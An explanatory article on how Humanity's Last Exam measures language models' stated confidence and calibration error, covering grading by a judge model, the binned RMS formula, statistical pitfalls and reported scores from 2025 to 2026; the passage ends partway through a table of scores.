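# Calibration of model confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

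## The exam and what it means for a model to be calibrated

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It was made by two San Francisco organisations, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and Scale AI, a company that produces data for building and evaluating AI systems. Tests of this kind, called benchmarks, usually measure only the share of questions a model gets right. HLE also measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Each model states its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%, and the makers compare those percentages with the results. Their main finding was that leading models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

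### Origin and versions

The exam grew out of a complaint that older tests had become too easy. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, co-authored two widely used benchmarks in 2021, one with undergraduate-level questions across many subjects and one with competition mathematics. Models answered almost at random at the time, but in *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024), Hendrycks told Reuters that the tests were "now crushed." On the test with undergraduate-level questions, Anthropic's Claude models scored about 77% in 2023 and almost 89% in 2024. Once every leading model scores near the top of a test, researchers call it saturated and can no longer use it to rank the models or track further progress.

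On 16 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI asked experts around the world for harder questions. Their call, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the eventual paper to anyone whose question was accepted. The organisers wanted answers that other experts in the field would accept, and they ruled out trick questions and anything about weapons. As a rule of thumb, they said a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Before any human reviewer saw a question, the organisers tried it on several leading models and kept it only if the models did badly.

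The exam came out on 23 January 2025 with 3,000 questions, alongside a preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The makers paid outsiders to report serious errors until 21 March, and on 3 April they finalized the exam at 2,500 questions. According to the leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they removed the errors that outsiders had correctly flagged, removed questions that a web search easily answered, and filled some of the gaps from a reserve pool. Models scored about the same on both versions. The makers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a model has overfitted to the public ones.

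The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published the peer-reviewed paper online in *Nature* on 28 January 2026, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an update of HLE-Rolling, an offshoot of the exam that it keeps correcting and to which it has added some harder questions from the reserve. An HLE score therefore means little without the name of the version.

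### The questions

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7%, engineering for 4% and other subjects for 9%. The makers emphasized mathematics because they regard hard mathematical problems as a test of reasoning that carries over to other fields. Any single figure for the whole exam, including one about confidence, therefore depends heavily on how a model handles the mathematics questions.

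About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest are exact match, which means the model has to produce a short answer, such as a number or a name, that agrees with the answer key. Around 14% of all questions require the model to read an image as well as text.

One sample question, from ecology, is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tissue where one of the tail muscles attaches. The model must give the number of paired tendons this bone supports. Another sample shows a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, which the model must translate.

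Short closed answers are easy to grade, and they make it possible to study a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard measures need only a confidence score for each question and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. That judgement is hard to make for an essay or a piece of advice, but easy for a question about the number of tendons under a hummingbird's tail, provided the answer key is right.

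### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the percentage that a model writes beside its answer as its chance of being right. Researchers can also measure confidence in other ways. Some use the probabilities that a language model computes for each fragment of text it produces. Others ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that different signals from one model can disagree, so its internal probabilities may be accurate while its written percentages are not, or the reverse. HLE uses the written percentage, which has the advantage of being visible to ordinary users.

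Accuracy is simply the share of questions whose answer is correct. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. In the example that Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) use in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, a well-calibrated model that writes 70% beside a set of answers should be correct on about 70% of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, put the condition formally. Let C be the stated confidence, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if

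Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

for every level of confidence c that it uses. The condition applies to groups of answers. One wrong answer at 70% is no evidence of bad calibration, since three in ten such answers ought to be wrong. A hundred answers at 70% of which only 20 are right would be strong evidence.

Now take two models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 20 right. Model A writes 90% beside every answer. Model B writes 20% beside every answer. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will call them equal. But Model A's percentages are 70 points too high, and this is what overconfidence means: stated confidence that is higher on average than accuracy. Model B's percentages are exactly right. It is perfectly calibrated. (The opposite fault, underconfidence, would appear if a model with 20 right answers wrote 5% beside all of them.)

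Nothing in Model B's output helps a user find the 20 correct answers among its 100, because every answer has the same 20% confidence. The model lacks discrimination, which is the degree to which a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, warns that a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence can look well calibrated while providing no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

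Suppose Model C also gets 20 questions right, but varies its percentages. It writes 80% beside 20 of its answers, of which 16 are right, and 5% beside the other 80, of which 4 are right. Both percentages are accurate, so Model C is as well calibrated as Model B, and its average confidence is the same 20%. But Model C's percentages help a user pick out the answers that are likely to be right. Someone who keeps only the answers marked 80% gets 16 right and 4 wrong, instead of the 20 right and 80 wrong they would get by keeping all 100.

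A model can also discriminate well while being badly calibrated. A hypothetical Model D sorts its answers just as Model C does but writes 95% for the stronger group and 85% for the weaker one. A user who knew the percentages were inflated could still use them to tell which answers were more likely to be right, but a user who took them at face value would trust 80 answers of which only 4 are right.

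| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Average confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 20 | 90% | No, overconfident | 0.5 |
| B | 20% on all 100 | 20 | 20% | Yes | 0.5 |
| C | 80% on 20 answers, 5% on 80 | 16 and 4 | 20% | Yes | 0.875 |
| D | 95% on 20 answers, 85% on 80 | 16 and 4 | 87% | No, overconfident | 0.875 |

The last column gives the usual measure of discrimination, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, so a model that always gives the same percentage scores 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the percentages, so the inflation in Model D leaves it unchanged.

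Calibration applies beyond AI. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces its definition to Dawid's 1982 work on the well-calibrated forecaster, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with separating calibration from a second quality called refinement. For example, a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on three days in ten and announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

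Informal explanations of calibration tend to blur these distinctions, and those that accompany HLE do too. Scale Labs describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy, which is weaker than the formal definition. For example, a model answering 100 questions could give 40% confidence for half of its answers and 0% for the other half, and get 10 of 50 right in each half. Its average confidence and accuracy would both be 20%, but each stated confidence would be wrong by 20 points. Han and colleagues, before they give their 70% example, compare a well-calibrated model to someone "who knows when they are likely to be right or wrong". This requires something the formal definition does not, which is that the model distinguish its stronger answers from its weaker ones. Model C does this, but Model B does not, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

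### Why the makers asked for confidence

HLE was so hard at its release that accuracy alone revealed little about how models behaved on it. If a model gets 5 questions in 100 right, most of what there is to learn concerns its 95 wrong answers, and whether it presented them as near-certain or marked them as guesses. The *Nature* paper argues that models which perform this badly should recognise their uncertainty instead of giving incorrect answers with confidence. Even when hardly anyone knows the answer to a question, a model can reasonably be expected to report low confidence in its guess.

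HLE's method of asking models for an answer and a confidence percentage came from SimpleQA, an earlier benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that researchers at OpenAI built. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA as a test of whether models "know what they know". According to the paper, an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and not attempt those on which it lacked confidence. The researchers graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and in a separate experiment they asked models for a best guess and a confidence percentage. Since HLE asks for an answer every time, the percentage is the main way a model can show doubt.

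That matters most where the user cannot check the answer, and HLE consists almost entirely of such questions. Few people could tell whether a stated number of hummingbird tendons was plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. As an example, they describe models answering legal questions with invented court decisions in a tone of complete certainty. Confidence also matters when software acts on a model's output without a human reader, because the software can stop or ask for help when the confidence score is low, but a falsely high score lets it continue with a wrong answer.

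A model that hedges on everything gives its user no signal, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note. But on an exam where a model gets nearly everything wrong, a low percentage beside nearly every answer is accurate. Even a user who saw Model B's 20% on every answer would know to check the answers before relying on them, whereas a user who saw Model A's 90% would have reason to rely on them all.

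Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy, but beside most scores it also lists calibration error, HLE's measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It asks readers to treat this as an important result. Developers mostly leave calibration out of their own reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

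## How answers and stated confidence are collected and graded

HLE's calibration error is calculated from 2,500 pairs of numbers, one pair per question. The first number is the model's stated confidence, and the second is 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model under test answers each question, and a second language model, the judge, reads and grades the response.

### From question to grade

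The documentation for the UK government's version of HLE includes a sample question about the axiom of choice, the set theory principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. AC(n) is a weaker version that covers only collections of sets with exactly n members each. The model must find the largest n for which AC(2) implies AC(n).

Before the question, the model receives a system prompt, an instruction that applies to whatever the user writes next. The prompt, which Phan and colleagues print in full, sets out a reply in three parts, headed "Explanation", "Answer" and "Confidence", and defines the last as "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". For models that don't accept a system prompt, the evaluators put the same text in an ordinary user message. The prompt includes no option to decline a question and no explanation of how the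 percentage will be scored.

The evaluators set the temperature to 0 where they can. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 the model picks the most probable word each time, so a second run should give much the same response. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini run only at temperature 1, and Phan and colleagues ran one of Google's Gemini models at 0.7. The standard procedure takes one response per question, so a model running at a higher temperature might have given a different answer or confidence percentage on another try.

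*HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and revise the exam's questions, keeps the official prompt but takes five responses per question at each model's default settings and averages their accuracy. Until December 2025, the UK government's code didn't combine stated confidence across repeated runs, so the calibration error for those runs could be wrong.

Suppose the model explains its reasoning about AC(n), answers 4 and writes 85%. The response goes to a judge, along with the question and the answer key. The judge is the 31 January 2025 version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It extracts the final answer from the response, explains whether that answer matches the key, gives a yes or no verdict, and records the stated confidence. If the key is also 4, the judge writes "yes" and 85, and the pair is (0.85, 1). If the model had answered 6 with the same confidence, the pair would be (0.85,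 0). The judge does not grade the model's explanation, so a correct guess counts as much as a correct answer supported by a proof.

The judge's prompt bars it from solving the problem itself or arguing for an answer other than the key. Its only job is to compare two answers, but on HLE that can be hard. In a worked example from Phan and colleagues, the key is

cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n)))

and the model's answer is

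cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)).

A program that compared the two strings of symbols would reject the answer. The judge used a half-angle identity to show that the expressions are equal, and marked it correct. The *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives cases like this as the reason for using a judge that can reason. (o3-mini was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own answers. With the key in front of it and orders not to solve anything, it probably had little room to favour itself.)

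### A missing percentage counts as 100%

The judge's prompt requires the judge to enter 100 when a response contains no confidence score. The UK government's version has the same rule.

When a model answers a question but omits its confidence, recording the missing figure as 100% affects a cautious model much more than an overconfident one. OpenAI's o1 stated 93% confidence on average on HLE, according to Han and colleagues, so the rule would typically add 7 points to the confidence recorded for an answer. For a model that usually states 20%, it would add 80 points.

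If a model replies only that it doesn't know, the judge enters "None" as the final answer, marks the response wrong and records a confidence of 100. The resulting pair of confidence and correctness is (1, 0), the same as for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

Suppose a model answers 1,500 of the 2,500 questions, states 30% confidence in each answer and gets 450 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. It declines the other 1,000 without giving a percentage, and the judge records them as wrong answers with 100% confidence. This raises the model's average confidence from 30% to 58%, while its accuracy over the whole exam is 18%. Its calibration error rises from zero to roughly 60%. If the model had added "Confidence: 0%" to each refusal, the error would have stayed at zero.

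The rule is defensible when the model gives an answer, because a user who sees no sign of doubt may well take the answer as certain, but this reasoning does not apply to refusals.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which used SimpleQA's confidence prompt, reports that models almost always state a confidence near zero when they decline to answer or say they don't know.

Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of questions unattempted and GPT-4o only 1%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that, on the same test, the later models gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini declined 52% and 1% of questions, though their accuracy was almost the same (22% and 24%). Refusals are probably rarer on HLE, whose prompt asks for an answer every time. But if models refuse without giving a percentage,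 the rule will raise the calibration error of some models and not others. Anyone who runs the exam can check for this by counting the responses that have no confidence line.

SimpleQA avoids part of the problem by giving unattempted questions a separate grade. Hazy Research, a Stanford lab, has added that grade to its own HLE grader, which still counts an empty response as not correct.

### When the judge is wrong

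A grading mistake changes the second number in a pair and leaves the stated confidence as it was. Let a be the true accuracy of a group of answers, f the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The recorded accuracy is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If only 10 answers are right, the judge will on average reject 0.5 of them and accept 4.5 wrong ones. Recorded accuracy rises to 14%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 80 points to 76, so a badly overconfident model looks slightly better than it is. If 90 answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the judge's errors lower recorded accuracy to 86% and create a gap of 4 points. Errors of this size can't explain a calibration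 error of 80%, but they could make up much of an error of 5%.

To check how often such judges err, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses and disagreed with the grader, a version of ChatGPT, on only two. In another check, a human answered 1,000 of the questions and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of those 56 turned out on inspection to be right. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of the ones marked wrong.

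HLE's formulas are presumably harder to compare with a reference answer than SimpleQA's answers, which are mostly names, dates and numbers. During question collection, when GPT-4o was the judge, the HLE organisers warned reviewers that automatic grading sometimes rejected right answers. The prompt for o3-mini allows numerical answers "within a small margin of error" without specifying the margin. Scale Labs acknowledges that a different judge or prompt could give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision, and it encourages evaluators to publish the judge and prompt they use. The judge can also misread the stated confidence, for instance by taking a percentage from the explanation.

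### SimpleQA's two ways of measuring confidence

OpenAI released SimpleQA on 30 October 2024, about three months before HLE. Its confidence prompt is shorter than HLE's and asks for no explanation. Wei and colleagues found that answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but that the models were consistently overconfident. o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

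The second method uses repeated answers instead of a written percentage. The researchers asked a model the same question 100 times at temperature 1, so that its answers could vary, and grouped identical answers. They treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence, so if 63 of 100 responses name the same person, the confidence is 63%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) and the paper both report that accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and that the two were roughly equal for o1-preview.

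Han and colleagues acknowledge that resampling gave better calibration on SimpleQA, but they judged it impractical on hard reasoning tests because it takes 100 times the compute. For HLE it would mean 250,000 responses from each model, many of them with long stretches of reasoning. Grouping the answers would also be harder, because the string matching that Wei and colleagues could use would put the two trigonometric expressions above in separate groups. Resampling also measures how often a model repeats an answer, while HLE sets out to measure the confidence the model states. A model that makes the same mistake 100 times would get a confidence of 100%, even if it wrote 20% beside the answer each time.

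### What one change to the prompt did

In April 2025 Han and colleagues tested how much a model's stated confidence depends on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on HLE than its predecessors, and they wanted to know whether it was just less confident about everything. They gave it GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems that leading models almost always solve, so a well-calibrated model should be highly confident on nearly all of them.

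o3 got 96.7% right but stated 84% on average, for a calibration error of 24%. The error is larger than the 13-point difference between the averages because HLE's formula gives extra weight to large gaps, and o3 had put very low percentages beside some of its answers. The researchers could see no obvious pattern in when it did so. They therefore changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score as well as of the answer.

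| Model | Accuracy, original prompt | Average confidence, original → changed | Calibration error, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% → 90% | 24% → 9% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% → 99% | 3% → 3% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% → 100% | 4% → 4% |
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% → 100% | 4% → 4% |

o3 stopped giving confidence scores below 50%, and its calibration error fell to 9%. Its accuracy barely changed, at 96.9%. The extra words changed o3's percentages even though it never gave the requested explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment why they worked.

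A calibration error from a single prompt therefore measures the model and the prompt together. Using the same prompt for every model is fair in one sense, but the change moved o3 by 15 points and the other three models not at all, so a different standard prompt could put the models in a different order. Even the official wording varies slightly. Han and colleagues' version asks for an "Exact Answer" where the one in the HLE paper asks for an "Answer". This difference may matter too, since the change that moved o3 also looked harmless.

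The percentages depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as the prompt. With the original wording, o4-mini's average confidence was 99% on GSM8K and 77% on HLE. The changed prompt reduced o3's calibration error on GSM8K by raising confidence that was too low, but it might not help on HLE. On that benchmark, o3's confidence was too high, so raising it would have increased the error.

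## How the calibration error is computed

The scoring code turns a model's 2,500 pairs of confidence and correctness into one percentage. It groups answers with similar confidence into bins and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The calibration error is a kind of average of the gaps between the two.

### The formula

Phan and colleagues took the code from an earlier project on image recognition. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) had introduced *PixMix*, a way of training image classifiers on photographs mixed with fractals, and one of their tests was whether the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy. The calculation has five steps:

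1. Sort the answers from the lowest stated confidence to the highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins that hold equal numbers of answers.
3. In each bin, subtract the share of right answers from the average confidence.
4. Square that gap and multiply it by the bin's share of all the answers.
5. Add up the results and take the square root.

As a formula:

calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ)² )

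N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and confₖ and accₖ are the average stated confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The formula is a root-mean-square (RMS) average, so papers often call the result the RMS calibration error.

Every bin holds the same number of answers, so the boundaries between bins depend on the model's stated confidences. If nearly all of these are between 90% and 100%, nearly all of the bins will lie in that range. Hendrycks and colleagues call this adaptive binning.

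The bin size is probably 100 answers, which would give 25 bins for the full exam. Scale Labs says only that HLE keeps the default settings of the PixMix code. But *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019), an earlier paper on image classifiers with the same first author as PixMix, used the same formula with bins of 100 predictions.

Lee and Chowdhary (2025) print a function of the same kind in *AssertBench*, which tests whether models stand by a fact when the user denies it. The function sorts answers into bins of 50 and adds any left over to the last bin, which can therefore be almost twice as large as the others.

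### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap (points) | Gap squared | Squared gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 10% | 85 | 7,225 | 2,890 |
| 80% | 400 | 20% | 60 | 3,600 | 1,440 |
| 50% | 200 | 15% | 35 | 1,225 | 245 |

The last column adds up to 4,575, and the square root of 4,575 is 67.6. The calibration error is 67.6%. (The table treats each level as one bin. Bins of 100 would split the answers ten ways and give the same result, provided accuracy was the same throughout each level.)

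A plain weighted average of the three gaps would be 65%. The RMS figure is higher because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Answers given at 95% confidence account for 52% of the plain average (34 of the 65 points) but 63% of the squared total.

The difference between the calibration error and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is bigger when the gaps are concentrated in fewer answers. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high in every bin has an average gap of 20 points and a calibration error of 20%. A model that is perfectly calibrated on half of its answers and 40 points too high on the other half has the same average gap, but its calibration error is 28%.

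Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) also square the gaps in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, arguing that extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm in practice. That seems right for an exam like HLE. A user can make some allowance for a stated confidence of 50% that should have been 15%, but may stop checking answers when the model states 95% and should have stated 10%.

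Squaring also removes the sign of each gap. A bin where confidence is 30 points too low adds as much to the error as a bin where it is 30 points too high, and the two can't cancel out. The calibration error alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a reader also needs the model's average confidence and accuracy.

### The lower limit

Those two averages also set a minimum for the calibration error. Write gₖ for the gap in bin k and wₖ for the bin's share of the answers. The weighted average of the gaps, Σ wₖgₖ, is just the model's average confidence minus its overall accuracy, since the bins together contain every answer once. Call this difference G. Then

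(calibration error)² = Σ wₖgₖ² = G² + Σ wₖ(gₖ − G)²

The final term measures how much the gaps vary from bin to bin. It can't be negative because it is a sum of squares, so the calibration error is at least the size of G.

In the worked example, the model's average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 15%, so G, the gap between them, is 65 points. The squared total of 4,575 is the sum of 4,225, which is 65², and 350 from variation in the gap between bins. A model reaches the minimum only if its gap is the same in every bin.

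The calibration error is at least the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, however the answers are binned, as long as the bins cover all of them. A model with 10% accuracy and 90% average confidence must therefore have a calibration error of at least 80%. The actual error can be well above this minimum, as o3's was on GSM8K.

### Published figures below the limit

In April 2025, Han and colleagues published accuracy, average confidence and calibration error on HLE for four OpenAI models. All four reported errors are lower than the minimum possible given the reported accuracy and average confidence.

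| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Lowest possible error | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9% | 57% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6% | 80% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0% | 83% |

Rounding explains only part of this. Even if o1's average confidence were 92.5% and its calibration error 83.5%, the error would still be a point too low. The figures for o4-mini and o3-mini are also inconsistent under the most generous rounding.

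Only o3's figures could pass, but its calibration error would then be at the minimum, which requires the same gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin. Han and colleagues report that o3's confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. Accuracy would therefore have to rise by one point for every point of confidence, but they saw no strong relationship between the two.

A small programming error would account for the numbers. If the code sorts the answers into bins correctly but the loop that adds up the squared gaps stops one bin early, it leaves out the most confident bin, which usually has one of the largest gaps on HLE. The code would still divide by the full number of answers, so the result could fall below the limit.

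For o1, the squared error over all bins must be at least 85², or 7,225. If the last 100 answers carried 100% confidence and were right as often as the rest, the gap between their confidence and accuracy was 92 points, and they contributed 4% of 92², or about 339. Leaving them out lowers the minimum squared error to 6,886. Its square root is about 83, which matches the reported error of 83%. On the same assumption, the minimum for each of the other three models drops to its reported error or below.

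Han and colleagues also published figures that allow a better test. They replaced each model's percentages with random ones, drawn evenly between 0 and 100, and recalculated the calibration error. Since the random percentages have nothing to do with the answers, anyone can work out roughly what the formula should give. For a model with accuracy a (written as a fraction), the expected error over all bins is

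√(1/3 − a + a²)

apart from a small addition for chance.

| Model | Published error with random confidence | Expected, all bins | Expected, last bin left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36% | 41% | 35–38% |
| o4-mini | 39% | 43% | 37–40% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 42% | 47% | 39–43% |
| o1 | 45% | 51% | 44–48% |

The ranges in the last column allow for a last bin of 100 to 199 answers, because a run that loses even one of the 2,500 responses leaves a remainder. All four published figures are several points below what the full formula predicts and fall inside the range for a missing last bin. A plain average of the gaps, without squaring, would give 34%, 35%, 38% and 43%, which is too low in every case.

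This is good but indirect evidence for a skipped bin. Checking the loop in HLE's scoring script would confirm or rule out that explanation. Lee and Chowdhary's printed function can't do this because it is their own version, and its loop covers every bin.

If the script does skip the last bin, the effect on the scores of very overconfident models is small. o1's error would be about 85% instead of 83%, so it would still be badly overconfident. The omission is still a problem because it removes the answers a model was surest of, and HLE's confidence scores are meant largely to show how often such answers are wrong. It could also remove refusals. A missing percentage counts as 100%, so refusals without one would sort to the end of the list, and up to about a hundred of them could be left out of the calculation.

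The effect is larger on shorter exams. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 theorems from theoretical computer science that models must prove, follows HLE's method and uses "the released implementation" with bins of 40. This gives eight bins of 40 and a last bin of 78. If the code skips the last bin, the result leaves out the fifth of the proofs in which the models were most confident.

### What chance adds

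A perfectly calibrated model would still not score zero. Imagine one that writes 25% beside every answer and is right a quarter of the time. A bin of 100 answers should contain 25 right ones, but one bin will happen to have 21 and another 30, and the formula counts each departure as a gap. For a bin of n answers with true accuracy a, the typical size of the departure is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

With a = 0.25 and n = 100, chance alone gives this model a calibration error of about 4.3 percentage points. The error would be 5 points for a model that is right half the time and 3 points for one that is right a tenth of the time.

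A longer exam would not reduce the part of the calibration error that comes from noise in the bins. Each bin holds 100 questions, so adding questions would create more bins that are each as noisy as before, and only larger bins would reduce the effect.

The square of the measured error is the sum of the squares of the true error and the noise from chance, so noise inflates small errors substantially but hardly changes large ones. With 4.3 points of noise, a true error of 80% becomes about 80.1%, and a true error of 5% becomes 6.6%.

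*TCSAlgBench* has results near the bottom of the scale. Three settings of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced acceptable proofs for only about 2% of the theorems, and their calibration errors were between 1.7% and 2.5%. With bins of 40, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with that success rate an error of roughly 2%. The measure therefore can't separate these three results from perfect calibration, and the order among them means nothing. (Whether the model could tell its few good proofs from the rest is a separate question.)

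### How the choice of bins changes the result

Larger bins would reduce the noise, but they hide real errors. The model in the earlier example states 40% confidence for half of its 100 answers and 0% for the rest, and gets 10 right in each half. Its calibration error is zero with a single bin of 100 answers but 20% with two bins of 50.

Small bins overstate the calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model that always gives 25% confidence would have an expected error of about 2% with bins of 500 answers, 4% with bins of 100 and 14% with bins of 10. With one answer per bin, the error would reach 43%, and its square would be the Brier score, a different measure that is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model unless all its confidences are 0% or 100%.

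Roelofs and colleagues measured these distortions by simulation. They built artificial models with realistic patterns of confidence and a known calibration error, drew samples of answers from them, and compared the estimate from each sample with the known value. In one experiment, the artificial model was perfectly calibrated and imitated the confidence of a real image classifier. When they drew a million samples of 200 answers each and sorted the answers in each sample into 15 bins of equal width, the most common method at the time, the estimates were systematically too high.

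The distortion was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width, which supports the method HLE inherited. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, so no fixed number suits every test.

They recommend two corrections. One estimates how much of each bin's gap is due to chance and subtracts it. The other, which they developed, increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy rises steadily from the least confident bin to the most confident. It assumes that a model's accuracy rises with its confidence, which is plausible for the image classifiers they studied but doubtful for a model like o3 on HLE, where Han and colleagues saw no such rise.

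The choice of bins can also affect which method for correcting confidence appears to work best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on each of ten image classifiers. The standard estimate of calibration error gave the same answer as their best reconstruction of the true error for three classifiers, and their own estimate did so for seven.

*Calibration in One Go* (2026), a paper on training image classifiers to be accurate and calibrated together, shows how much the number of bins matters at different levels of error. It gives the RMS calibration error of the same models with 10, 15, 100 and 500 bins. On photographs of house numbers, the error of an ordinary classifier rose from 5.0% with 10 bins to 8.9% with 500, while that of one of the specially trained classifiers nearly tripled, from 2.0% to 5.6%. On a harder set of images, where the ordinary classifier was much worse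 calibrated, its error rose only from 27.7% to 32.5%.

The first models tested on HLE had calibration errors between 73% and 89%. The choice of bins can have little effect on errors this large, because most of the error comes from the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is the same with any bins. The choice matters more as errors fall. A difference of two or three points between models with errors near 5% could come entirely from chance or from the bin size.

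Published descriptions of HLE's method don't all agree on the bins. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 bins of equal width between 0% and 100%, which conflicts with the adaptive binning in *PixMix*. Han and colleagues' charts may add to the confusion, because they plot accuracy in ten bins of equal width. The reported scores fit better with bins that each hold the same number of answers. With 20 bins of equal width, the last would hold every answer given with at least 95% confidence, probably a large share of o1's. A script that skipped that bin would have reported an error far below 83%.

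## What the reported scores showed from January 2025 to late 2026

Calibration errors on HLE fell from 73–89% for the first models tested to 38–57% for most leading models in November 2026. Accuracy rose from less than 10% to more than 50% over the same period, and a model that answers more questions correctly will usually have a lower calibration error even if its stated confidence stays the same. The rise in accuracy is enough to explain the whole decline for Google's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also became less overconfident relative to their accuracy, though not steadily.

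### Scores by date

The launch scores below and those of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 come from the *Nature* paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Han and colleagues published the April 2025 figures. The other scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboard, with model names taken from copies of its results dated 15 August 2025, 18 February 2026 and 1 May 2026. Those copies don't include the top two entries from November 2026, so those are listed by position. Each date is the month by which a score was on record, so some of the models came out earlier.

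| On record by | Model | Developer | Accuracy | Error if always 100% sure | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2025 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.7% | 97% | 89% |
| Launch, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 4.1% | 96% | 84% |
| Launch, January 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 4.6% | 95% | 88% |
| Launch, January 2025 | o1 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 92% | 83% |
| Launch, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | DeepSeek | 8.5% | 92% | 73% |
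| April 2025 | o3-mini (text only) | OpenAI | 13.4% | 87% | 80% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | 18.1% | 82% | 57% |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 20.3% | 80% | 34% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 7.8% | 92% | 75% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 11.5% | 88% | 71% |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 21.6% | 78% | 72% |
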